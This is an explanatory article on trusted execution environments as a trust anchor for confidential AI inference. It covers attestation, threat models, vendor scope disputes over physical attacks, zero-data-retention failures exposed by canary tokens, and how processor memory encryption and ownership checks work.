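# Trusted execution environments as a trust anchor among mutually distrusting parties

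## What problem arises when people who distrust one another share a computation?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a processor that keeps a program's code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. The processor can also send a remote party signed evidence of which program it loaded. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia build some form of the technology into their chips, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have it. The wider field is called confidential computing. TEEs matter most when several parties need a shared computation and none of them wants to depend on the others' honesty.

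Running AI models is this kind of work. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patient records and suggest diagnoses. A developer has trained a suitable model and keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. Neither owns enough hardware, so a cloud company rents them the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security company and an AI developer, describes the same three roles in inference, which means running a trained model on new input.

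| Party | Wants hidden | Wants proved | Could cheat by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patient records and the model's answers | That the agreed program, and no other, receives the records and keeps no copy | Copying the weights, if it can get at the machine, or imitating the model from its answers |
| Developer | Weights and architecture of the model | That only a program it has approved can decrypt the weights | Keeping the records to train its next model, or serving a cheaper model than it sold |
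| Cloud company | Little of its own | That it cannot see what its customers process | Copying records and weights alike, or altering the answers |

The cloud company itself wants to show that it cannot read the records. It then cannot leak them through a careless employee, and it can sell to hospitals that would otherwise buy their own machines. Even if the company is honest, a bribed administrator or an intruder with an administrator's stolen password can cheat, because either has the same powers over the machine as the company. The hospital also cannot rely on the developer and the cloud company to watch each other, since the two might share the records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require secrecy that does not depend on trusting either of the other parties.

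### Why ordinary encryption stops short

The hospital already encrypts its records on disk ("at rest") and as they cross the network ("in transit"). Both protections end when the computing begins. A language model turns the text of a record into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, and the processor needs the actual values to do this. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed of AI inference. So the server has to hold the key, decrypt the record and place the readable text in memory, where engineers call it "data in use".

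Whoever runs an ordinary server can read its memory. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, keeps the tables that map each program's memory onto the physical chips. These tables stop one program from reading another's data, but they don't stop the kernel, which can map any piece of memory for itself. On a cloud machine, the cloud company also controls the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel that creates and manages virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that the customer can treat as its own. The hypervisor allots physical memory to the virtual machine, and it can also pause the virtual machine, copy everything in that memory to a file, and start it again. Software inside the virtual machine may not notice the interruption. An engineer at the cloud company can then search the file for patient names or the model's weights.

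The same engineer who can read the data could also change a diagnosis before it leaves the machine, or disable the line of code that deletes each record after use. Adding a guard program does not prevent this, because the owner of the machine decides whether the guard runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module that isolates one process from the others. Somebody who can load another module can switch this one off.

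This problem arises because the designers of operating systems set out to protect programs from one another and the system from its programs. They had no reason to protect a program from the system, since the same person or firm normally owned both the computer and the data.

### What contracts leave unproved

Most customers of AI services today rely on a promise, usually "zero data retention" (ZDR), under which the provider agrees not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. In November 2026, several disclosures showed how little customers can tell about whether a provider keeps this promise.

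The largest test came from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers, stolen prompts, and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings that had no effect. The test used canary tokens, which are bait that triggers an alarm when someone uses it. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Only someone who had read the prompt could know its links or keys, so any use of one identified the prompt that had leaked.

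Attackers had been stealing data from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the worst breach, the attackers took every bait request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tested some of the keys within hours. The companies were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

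Other leaks involved no break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the news site anoni.net, describes a resale market in which the cheapest seller takes each request and can read and keep the customer's prompt by turning on logging. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried one after another to log in to the researchers' test servers. The summary also reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or as closed to data collection.

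Many of these requests pass through aggregators, firms that offer a single access point and forward each request to one of many providers. One aggregator, OpenRouter, announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list (an endpoint is a provider's access point for one model). This number overstates the proven failures because it includes endpoints removed only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting the canary method for regular use and checking network paths to find out where providers forward requests to third parties. This work is perhaps more revealing than the removals, because it shows that OpenRouter had been selling a privacy setting without fully knowing where the data went.

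MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, answered on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, the company said its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests that OpenRouter had classed as ZDR. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the logged links. In the requests it examined, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties beyond the opening of the links. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, states that unidentified parties opened the confidential links. The two accounts may well describe the same events. An outsider who sees a visit to a planted link knows that something read the prompt, but cannot tell from the visit alone whether it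 was a malware scanner or a thief, and here the explanation comes from MiniMax, the party under suspicion.

The case closest to the hospital's is that of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents and used a provider called Fireworks AI to run models. According to the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to hold only synthetic test material. Four days later Fireworks said that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and by 8 November it was clear that they had stolen transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's help page as saying that, although Fireworks had promised by contract to keep nothing, "data was retained from the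 Fireworks endpoints that we used". EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) adds that the provider's zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting for business accounts is off by default and does not erase batch files that a customer uploaded earlier. It is unclear whether this explains why Notion's transcripts were kept.

A contract lets a customer sue over a breach, but only if the customer discovers it, and a contract cannot stop an intruder. Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that a zero-data-retention (ZDR) arrangement states a policy but gives the user no evidence that the software handling the request enforces it. Canary tokens, such as links planted in a prompt, can expose a reader who opens them, but they cannot detect a provider that stores every prompt and never opens the links.

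### Moving the guard into the processor

A TEE enforces protection in the processor hardware, beneath the hypervisor. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the processor blocks the operating system from accessing the TEE's memory, disables debugging features that could expose the running program, and produces a signed proof of the code it loaded. The *host* is the usual term for everything on the machine outside the TEE (the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator's own tools). An intruder with full control of the host should then find only encrypted data, not the prompts and keys that thieves found in the Dragos case.

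The signed proof depends on three standard tools of cryptography. One is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-384, for example, turns a file of any length into 384 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So if the program on a distant machine has the same hash as the program the hospital approved, the hospital can treat the two as identical.

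A *digital signature* links a message to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps a private key *s* and publishes a matching public key *p*. The signer computes σ = Sign(*s*, *m*) from a message *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*p*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *s* signed exactly that message. This check does not show whose key *p* is, so a cheat could easily make a key pair and claim that it belongs to a processor. A *public-key certificate* guards against this with a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to a given holder. For a TEE, the authority is normally the chip maker, which certifies the keys of its processors.

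The processor hashes the program it loads and signs a report that contains the hash. The hospital checks the chip maker's certificate and the processor's signature, then compares the hash with the one it expects. It sends the records only if all three checks pass, and it encrypts them so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt them. The developer runs the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

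The hospital can check a signature against a certificate and the certificate against the chip maker's public key, but it has no practical way to open the processor and confirm that the circuits hash what they are supposed to hash. The *trust anchor* is the component where checking ends and assumption begins. The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is broader and includes all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security claim. "Trusted" here means only that the user is exposed if the part fails. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB for the hospital's records includes the hypervisor and the operator's tools. A TEE removes these from the TCB but keeps the processor, its firmware and the program inside the TEE. If that program writes each record to an outside log, the hardware will not prevent it. Kang points to a case from the same November in which an attacker could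 read requests at Phala, a provider that uses TEEs, although the hardware worked as designed.

### From the boot chip to the confidential GPU

Around the turn of the century, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) gave ordinary PCs a way to prove to a distant party what software they were running. The TPM is a small security chip that an alliance of computer and software companies specified. As the computer starts, each stage of software hashes the next, and the TPM stores the results and can sign them. The programs still run in ordinary memory, so the TPM can report on a machine's software but hides nothing from the machine's operator. Arm's TrustZone, from the early 2000s, added a separate place to run code. It divides the processor into a "normal world" for the phone's operating system and a "secure world" for small jobs such as handling fingerprints and payment keys. The device maker largely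 decides what runs in the secure world, so TrustZone is a poor fit for a hospital that wants to bring its own program.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on sale from 2015, made the technology available to application programmers. They could put part of a program into an *enclave*, a TEE that protects a single process. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs evidence about the enclave for remote parties. Early versions had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and programmers usually had to split their software into protected and unprotected parts. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine. A customer can move existing software into such a *confidential virtual machine* with few changes, but the TCB is larger because it includes a complete operating system.

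Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. When the protection covered only the main processor, weights and prompts had to leave it to be used. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, extends isolation, encryption and attestation to the GPU. This made the hospital example practical for models of a useful size.

### Security against the owner

Trusted computing had bitter opponents from early on. In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, proposed calling it "treacherous computing" because it secures a computer against its owner, letting outside companies decide what it will do against the owner's wishes. A film studio could refuse to send a film to any PC whose software the user had modified, and a software company could make documents that only its own program would open.

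A TEE restrains the owner of the computer, and cloud customers want it for that reason. The PC buyer of 2002 owned both the machine and the data on it. A hospital that uses a cloud service owns only the data, and the TEE restrains the cloud company, which owns the machine. In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override", which would let the owner of a computer make it issue whatever evidence about its software the owner chose. That would have protected the PC buyer from a film studio, but in a data centre it would let the cloud company forge the report on which the hospital relies.

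The objection still applies when the user does own the machine. One use of a TEE that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list is to deliver a model to a customer's own premises without letting the customer see the weights. If the hospital bought the server and put it in its basement, the developer could use the TEE to keep the hospital out of part of its own computer, much as the film studio would have done. The hospital may accept this to get a good model, but it would then want some other assurance about what the hidden program does with its patients' records.

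## Whom does a TEE defend against, and whom must its users still trust?

The definition of what a TEE should do is fairly settled. The Confidential Computing Consortium is the trade body of the chip makers, cloud companies and software firms in this field. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020, last revised November 2022) requires a TEE to provide "a level of assurance" of three properties. *Data confidentiality* means that unauthorised parties cannot view data while the TEE is working on it. *Data integrity* means that they cannot add, remove or alter this data, and *code integrity* means the same for the program's code. The hospital needs all three, since an engineer who can alter the program or the data can do as much harm as one who reads the records.

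Five more properties are optional. A TEE may hide the program as well as the data, block unauthorised programs from starting, run any program rather than a fixed set of operations, or recover from a compromised state once the flaw is fixed. It may also offer *attestability*, the ability to produce the signed evidence, called an *attestation report*, that the hospital checks.

Attestability is optional for a TEE, although the hospital's whole arrangement depends on it. The consortium defines confidential computing more narrowly, requiring it to take place in an *attested* TEE. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine and never checks a report has a TEE but is not doing confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) ranks this as the lowest of three levels of adoption. The hardware barrier is present, but if someone moves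 the program to a machine with the barrier switched off, the data is unprotected. At the second level, a key service checks the report before releasing a key. The third level adds a hash of the application and removes remote logins, so that staff cannot quietly change the program after it starts.

### The attacker who runs the machine

The Confidential Computing Consortium wants a TEE to keep out the "owner/operator/pwner" of a machine, where "pwner" is hackers' slang for an intruder who has taken it over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine in the inference system except for the inside of the TEE, as well as the system's networks and storage, including the storage that holds the developer's encrypted weights.

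Chip makers have gradually come to design against this attacker. In the design paper for SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats the host's start-up firmware, the hypervisor, device drivers, plug-in devices and other customers' virtual machines as malicious, and assumes that they may work together. For the two earlier versions of the technology, AMD had assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", which covered a cloud company with buggy software but not a malicious one.

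A hostile hypervisor can do harm without reading any data. It could restore an old copy of a memory page, so that a patient's withdrawn consent looks valid again, or map two pages to the same physical location, so that writing to one corrupts the other. It could also interrupt the program at a chosen moment or misreport the processor's features. An attacker who controls the machine's firmware could roll the security processor back to an older version with a known vulnerability. AMD lists all of these attacks and built defences against them into SEV-SNP, though the customer has to turn some of them on.

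The hardware does not protect data on disks or networks, so the program inside the TEE must encrypt whatever it writes or sends. AMD recommends encrypting the whole disk. The program must also verify the identity of whatever it communicates with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it skips the certificate check, an attacker on the network could pose as the key service.

The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, names two attackers besides the operator. One is another customer on the same physical machine. The other is an insider at the customer, such as an engineer at the developer who can log in to the confidential virtual machine. The barrier around the TEE does not stop an engineer who can already log in, so the consortium's third level removes remote logins.

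### In scope and out of scope

An attack is "in scope" if the designers commit to resisting it. The consortium sorts attacks into eight kinds, each shown here with an example from the hospital's point of view.

| Kind of attack | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software | In | A rogue administrator uses the hypervisor to copy the virtual machine's memory |
| Protocol | In | An intruder tampers with the attestation exchange, so that the hospital sends its records to the wrong program |
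| Cryptographic | In | A quantum computer breaks the algorithm behind the chip maker's signatures |
| Basic physical | In | A technician chills the memory chips, pulls them out and reads what is left in them (a "cold boot" attack) |
| Basic supply chain | In | Someone adds a debugging port to the server before delivery |
| Sophisticated physical | Out | A laboratory opens the processor and probes its circuits with an electron microscope |
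| Chip supply chain | Out | A factory employee copies the secret key that goes into a processor |
| Availability | Out | The cloud company switches the machine off |

Being in scope is weaker than it sounds. Cryptographic attacks are on the list, but the Confidential Computing Consortium concedes that it is generally impractical to replace a broken cipher in hardware. It also allows for "grey areas" that some vendors cover and others do not, particularly in integrity, rollback and replay. (A *replay* attack presents old data as if it were current.)

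Side channels are not among the eight kinds. A *side channel* leaks information through timing, memory access patterns or power use rather than through the program's intended output. The consortium says confidentiality depends on the assumption that there are no exploitable side channels, and it makes chip makers, software suppliers and application programmers jointly responsible for meeting that assumption. AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent attacks that track how a program uses the processor's caches, and AMD tells programmers to write sensitive code that does not leak information. Google excluded leaks through memory access patterns from its security review of TDX 1.5, although its reviewers knew of the risk. A hospital might assume that the chip maker has dealt with side channels while the chip maker expects the developer to do so.

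Vendors deliberately leave availability out of a TEE's guarantees. A cloud company must be able to take back a machine from a customer who has stopped paying or whose program is out of control, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control and can forcibly end a virtual machine. A hostile operator can use the same power to deny the hospital's virtual machine processor time. Intel's security specification for Linux inside TDX excludes denial of service because the hypervisor controls all the resources that the virtual machine uses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) credits TEEs with confidentiality and integrity, and discusses availability as a strength of blockchains, which run on a group of machines that must agree.

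A hospital that needs diagnoses at any hour therefore needs a second provider or a fallback that doesn't use the model. Protecting secrecy can make outages more likely. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, points out that customers who keep their decryption keys away from the cloud company depend on two sites and the link between them. A failure in any of the three stops the service.

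### The dispute over physical access

The consortium's examples of basic physical attacks include "bus and cache monitoring". This should cover a technician who clips a recording device onto the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory, but the chip makers promise less protection than that.

AMD covers cold boot attacks but puts "attacking the DDR bus while the VM is actively running" out of scope (DDR is the usual type of server memory), reasoning that such attacks are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. Strictly, this exclusion concerns attackers who alter memory, and AMD's list of physical attacks doesn't include attackers who only listen to the bus.

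In its white paper on TDX, Intel goes further than AMD and covers some attempts to capture or modify the contents of memory. However, TDX "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks", in which someone records encrypted memory and later feeds it back. Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, gives the current position for both SGX and TDX. Intel expects both to protect confidentiality and integrity and to prevent replay when the attack comes from software. For physical attacks, it lists confidentiality as "Partial", replay as "No", and integrity as "Partial" or "No", depending on the mode in which the server runs. Confidentiality is only partial because the encryption holds against somebody who sees the encrypted memory once, as in a cold boot attack, but not against somebody who watches it change, as with a bus monitor. Intel therefore excludes much of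 what the consortium includes.

A buyer could easily miss the limits on a TEE's protection against physical attacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* states, without qualification, that TDX protects virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks". When researchers broke several TEEs with a device on the memory bus, Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The consortium's definition partly supports him, because it counts the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access among the possible unauthorised parties. AMD and Intel have answered reports of such attacks by pointing to their published scope, AMD in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and Intel in a security announcement (2025).

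The chip maker's statement matters most to the hospital because it describes the product. The Confidential Computing Consortium has since moved closer to the vendors' position, writing in May 2026 that confidential computing does not protect against all physical attacks and relies partly on the physical security of the data centre.

A customer who relies on the data centre must also know that the machine is in one. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, note that attestation does not show who operates the machine. A genuine processor in a garage can produce as good a report as one behind guards and cameras.

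The gap matters even more to developers of models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, which sets out five levels of security for model weights. The top two levels, meant for such models, require the TEE to include protection against physical attacks. On a plain reading, Intel's "Partial" and "No" do not meet that requirement.

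### Who remains trusted

The hospital has to rely on the chip maker even for protection against attacks that are in scope. Outsiders judge these processors from the makers' documentation and from the work of researchers who look for flaws. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products, but according to ANSSI, as of October 2025 none of its profiles covered the secure remote execution that confidential computing needs.

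The hospital also depends on the signing infrastructure behind the chip maker's certificates. Anyone who stole a processor's key, or forced the maker to hand it over, could sign a false report about a program running outside any TEE. ANSSI puts anyone with great power to coerce suppliers in the same class as a dishonest manufacturer, and this class is out of scope.

The TCB also includes firmware and other low-level software from the chip maker, which have had serious flaws. In a joint security review with Microsoft, Intel described three flaws that broke TDX's central security guarantee. They let an attacker forge attestation data or take over the TDX module, the Intel software that separates protected virtual machines from the hypervisor. Google's reviewers could not examine Intel's code for verifying the system's security configuration because they did not have the source.

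Users must also trust the author of the program inside the TEE. AMD treats the virtual machine as fully trusted and leaves it to defend its own interfaces.

Users can easily overlook that they must also trust the *verifier*, the party or program that checks an attestation report against a policy. Suppose the developer stores the key to its weights in the cloud company's own key service, with a rule that only an approved TEE may use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company could bypass the rule and decrypt the weights itself. Anyone with permission to edit the rule could also decrypt them. The developer therefore has to control the key service itself. Similarly, if the hospital never checks a report and accepts the developer's word that it was in order, the hospital is trusting the developer as its verifier.

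### How much code each design asks users to trust

A process enclave such as Intel SGX has the smallest TCB. This TCB consists of the processor, its firmware, the Intel software that signs reports, and whatever code the customer puts into the enclave. It excludes even the customer's operating system. A reviewer can read all the code in a small enclave. However, many customers avoid splitting an existing application by running all of it inside the enclave on a "library OS", a cut-down operating system. This enlarges the TCB, and ANSSI notes that the added code is often unverified.

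The TCB of a confidential virtual machine includes the full operating system, the firmware that starts the machine, and either the TDX module on Intel machines or a separate security processor on AMD machines. The cloud company usually supplies the start-up firmware and a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip. So the TEE often runs code written by the company it is meant to keep out. ANSSI found that some cloud companies run the virtual TPM outside the protected machine, next to the hypervisor. In October 2025, ANSSI knew of no cloud offering that let a customer check every step from the firmware to the application. Customers who rent a whole physical server could already solve these problems, but only with expert engineering.

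Even so, the industry is moving towards the larger TCB. Intel will drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX, though SGX will get security updates into the early 2030s, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026). An earlier newsletter (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026) reported that early SGX customers could often keep the cloud company largely out of the attestation process, whereas with confidential virtual machines and GPUs, the evidence may come from several chip makers and the cloud company too.

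With AWS Nitro Enclaves, by contrast, the cloud operator is itself the trust anchor, because Amazon runs the hypervisor that isolates the enclave and signs the attestation report. The enclave protects a customer's secrets from the customer's own administrators and from intruders in its other software, but the customer must assume that Amazon behaves well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three grounds for that assumption: Amazon designed the system to prevent access by its own operators, it includes this guarantee in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the claims. They add that outsiders find such controls difficult to verify, and that a hypervisor flaw or a stolen hypervisor key could let an attacker forge reports. For the hospital, this arrangement is better than a bare promise of zero data retention, because a technical design and an outside review support it,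 but the hospital must still trust the cloud company.

The table below applies these points to the hospital's project, assuming it runs on a server with an Intel or AMD processor and a GPU that supports confidential computing. If the project used Nitro Enclaves, the last column would list Amazon as well as the chip maker.

| Party | Asset | Feared attacker | Protection from the TEE | Trust still required |
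|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patient records and the model's answers | An administrator or intruder at the cloud company; the developer | The host's software cannot read or alter records in memory, and the hospital can check which program receives them | Chip makers and their keys; the author of the program; whoever guards the building |
| Developer | Weights of the model | The same administrator or intruder; a hospital that wants its own copy | Only an approved program can obtain the key to the weights | Chip makers and their keys; its own programmers and key service; whoever guards the building |
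| Cloud company | Control of its servers and a name for discretion | A customer whose program will not give up the machine; an employee who sells data | The hypervisor can always stop a virtual machine, and employees can see less | Chip makers, whose flaws would expose its customers |

### Raising the price of an attack

The Confidential Computing Consortium accepts that there is no absolute security. It aims to make breaking into a TEE no longer "an economically or logically viable attack", and adds that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently from a thief.

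By this standard, the same server can be safe enough for one asset but not for another. An attack is worthwhile when the asset is worth more than the equipment, the bribes and the risk of prison. A week of a hospital's appointment letters is probably not worth attacking, but the weights of a leading model could justify a great deal of effort. The cost of an attack can also fall quickly, because researchers who find a method usually publish it. Schneier described the memory-bus attack of late 2025 as low in both cost and complexity.

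ANSSI is more sceptical than the consortium. It judges that confidential computing is not secure enough to withstand "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", partly because researchers have regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years since they appeared, and partly because customers cannot fully check the cloud offerings. It advises users who regard their cloud provider as potentially hostile to move to one they trust or use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access. ANSSI also concludes that the technology alone cannot satisfy the requirements on protection from non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud providers.

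TEEs are still fairly useful. ANSSI tells customers to turn on confidential virtual machines where they can, because these make it harder for an administrator to read memory directly and for a neighbour to exploit a side channel. They would also make it considerably harder for an intruder with a stolen password, much like the thieves in the Dragos test, to copy prompts from memory. ANSSI has little confidence that they would stop a cloud company that set out to get one hospital's records, using its own engineers and unlimited physical access to the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want secrecy that requires no trust in the other parties, but ANSSI's assessment implies that the products of 2025 did not provide it against such a company.

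ANSSI is most critical of ready-made "confidential services", in which the provider runs both the TEE and the program inside it, and many customers share the service. It holds that users can never meaningfully attest such a service and should treat it with as much caution as the ordinary version. A year later this looks too sweeping, because in October 2026 the AI company Cohere opened a public test of a service that lets customers verify the computing environment before they send any data. How useful this check is to a hospital depends on whether anyone outside the provider can establish what the measured program does.

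## How do encrypted memory and access control keep the machine's owner out?

A TEE keeps the host out of its memory with two mechanisms that people often confuse: access control inside the processor chip and encryption outside it. Data inside the chip is in readable form (*plaintext*), so the processor checks each attempt to use protected memory and refuses the host's. The server's main memory (DRAM) sits on separate chips, and the processor's checks cannot stop a technician from tapping the wires to them. The processor therefore encrypts data before sending it to DRAM, so that only *ciphertext* reaches the wires and the memory chips.

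Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with memory. AMD's two earlier versions of SEV encrypted memory but did not check which virtual machine owned it. A hypervisor could not read the hospital's records, but it could overwrite them or restore an old encrypted copy, and the processor would decrypt the result as usual.

### One value on its way to memory and back

When the program in the hospital's confidential virtual machine stores a patient's potassium level, the processor core translates the program's address into a physical location in memory and checks whether the virtual machine may use that location. The value then goes, still in plaintext, into a 64-byte line of the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip. On AMD processors, each cache line carries the number of the virtual machine that owns it, so the hypervisor cannot retrieve the value by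 reading the same address. Intel processors attach the number of an encryption key instead, with much the same effect.

When the cache later needs the space, it passes the line to the memory controller, the part of the processor chip that operates the DRAM. An engine in the controller encrypts the data with a temporary key unique to this virtual machine, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025). The ciphertext then crosses the memory bus to the DRAM.

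When the program reads the value back, the processor repeats the translation and the check. If the line is still in the cache, the core gets the plaintext from there and nothing crosses the bus. Otherwise the controller fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and puts the line in the cache. No software, including the hospital's own, ever handles the key.

| Place | State of the data | Barrier against the owner |
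|---|---|---|
| Core and its registers | Plaintext | The register contents go into protected memory before the hypervisor takes over |
| Cache | Plaintext | Ownership checks and tags |
| Memory controller | Plaintext on one side, ciphertext on the other | Its position inside the chip |
| Memory bus | Ciphertext | Encryption |
| DRAM | Ciphertext | Encryption, and ownership checks against the host's software |

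### How the processor checks who owns a page

The hypervisor assigns memory in *pages*, usually of 4 kilobytes. It still does this on a confidential machine, because the cloud company must be able to move memory from one customer to another. AMD and Intel therefore let the hypervisor assign pages but check what it does with them.

SEV-SNP uses a *reverse map table*, with an entry for every physical page that a virtual machine might receive. An ordinary page table maps addresses inside the virtual machine to physical pages, while the reverse map table maps each physical page back to its owner and the one address where it may appear. Each entry also has a flag that records whether the virtual machine has accepted the page. The hypervisor can change an entry only with a special instruction that clears the flag, and only the virtual machine can set it again.

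If the hypervisor swaps the page that holds patients' consents for another one, the new page's flag is clear, and the virtual machine's next access to it raises an exception. If the operating system inside keeps track of the addresses where it has already accepted pages, it can detect the swap and stop. An operating system that accepted every page it was offered would also accept the replacement.

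Intel's TDX module keeps the page tables for private memory where the hypervisor cannot write to them. To add a page, the hypervisor must call the module, which checks its own records and rejects the request if the page already has an owner. The virtual machine must also accept any page added while it is running. For memory that the virtual machine deliberately shares with the host, such as network buffers, the hypervisor keeps a separate, ordinary page table.

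| What the hypervisor tries | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a page with junk or with an old copy | The processor blocks the write, because the hypervisor is not the owner | The write clears an ownership mark on the line, and the virtual machine's next read causes an error that stops it |
| Making one physical page appear in two places | Each entry allows one owner and one address | The module's records allow one owner and one address |
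| Swapping a page in use for another | The new page lacks the virtual machine's acceptance | The hypervisor cannot edit the protected tables, and a new page needs acceptance |
| Reading a page | The hypervisor gets ciphertext or, on newer processors, nothing useful | The hypervisor gets a fixed value |

Intel's checks depend more on software, which makes flaws in the TDX module especially serious. AMD machines were for a long time weaker at blocking reads than writes. The reverse map table blocks the hypervisor's writes, but AMD originally let the hypervisor read a protected page in encrypted form because it considered ciphertext harmless. The ciphertext in these systems is not entirely harmless, and AMD later added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe on AMD's Zen 5 server processors in *TEE.fail*.

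### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

The standard cipher AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Intel's server TEEs use it in a form called AES-XTS, which makes the result depend on the address as well:

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is a 16-byte block of plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. T is the *tweak*, which the memory controller computes from the block's physical address with a second key, K₂. A cache line has four blocks, each with its own tweak.

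Because of the tweak, two pages full of zeros look different in memory, and a block copied to another address decrypts to garbage. But as long as the keys and the address stay the same, the same plaintext always gives the same ciphertext. This property makes the encryption *deterministic*, and AMD's memory encryption shares it.

Suppose the hospital's program examines one patient after another and writes each result to the same 16-byte block, as a zero for negative or a one for positive. Somebody who records every write to that address might see ciphertexts that begin as follows:

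9c41, 9c41, 07be, 9c41, 9c41, 07be

The observer cannot decrypt either value, but can see from the sequence that only two results occur and that the third and sixth patients had a different result from the other four. If positive results are rare, 07be probably means positive. An observer who knows the third patient's result from another source can work out all the others. Each ciphertext keeps the same meaning until the virtual machine restarts with a new key or the block moves to another physical address.

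The leak affects only blocks whose entire content repeats. If the program had stored a fresh random number beside each result, in the same 16 bytes, every ciphertext would have been different. Programmers can do this for a few sensitive values, but hardly for everything in memory. Chuang and colleagues exploited this kind of leak by compiling a dictionary of ciphertexts, which they used to recover secret signing keys from both Intel and AMD servers.

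### The replay protection that servers gave up

The first SGX processors did not have this weakness. They kept a counter for every cache line in protected memory and increased it with each write. The encryption used the counter, so writing the same value twice produced two unrelated ciphertexts. The processor also used a secret key to compute a short checksum of the data, its address and its counter, and stored the result.

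An attacker could bring back a withdrawn consent only by restoring the old data, checksum and counter together. All three were in DRAM, so this was possible in principle. Intel prevented it with an *integrity tree*. Each group of eight counters had its own checksum, which depended on a counter one level higher, and so on up to a top level that never left the processor chip. The attacker could restore everything in DRAM but not the top of the tree, so the processor would detect a mismatch at the next read and shut down its memory protection until a restart.

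The tree's overhead grows with the size of memory. 128 megabytes holds about two million cache lines, and a tree that joins them in groups of eight needs seven levels to reach a single root. One terabyte holds 17 billion lines and needs twelve levels. A read that misses the cache may have to fetch and check entries on several levels before the program can continue. The counters and checksums also took up about a quarter of the protected memory on early SGX machines.

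Intel dropped the integrity tree when it moved SGX to servers. Chuang and colleagues say it did so to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The old limit would have ruled out the hospital's project, since even the virtual machines Gu and colleagues used to test a single GPU had 64 gigabytes each.

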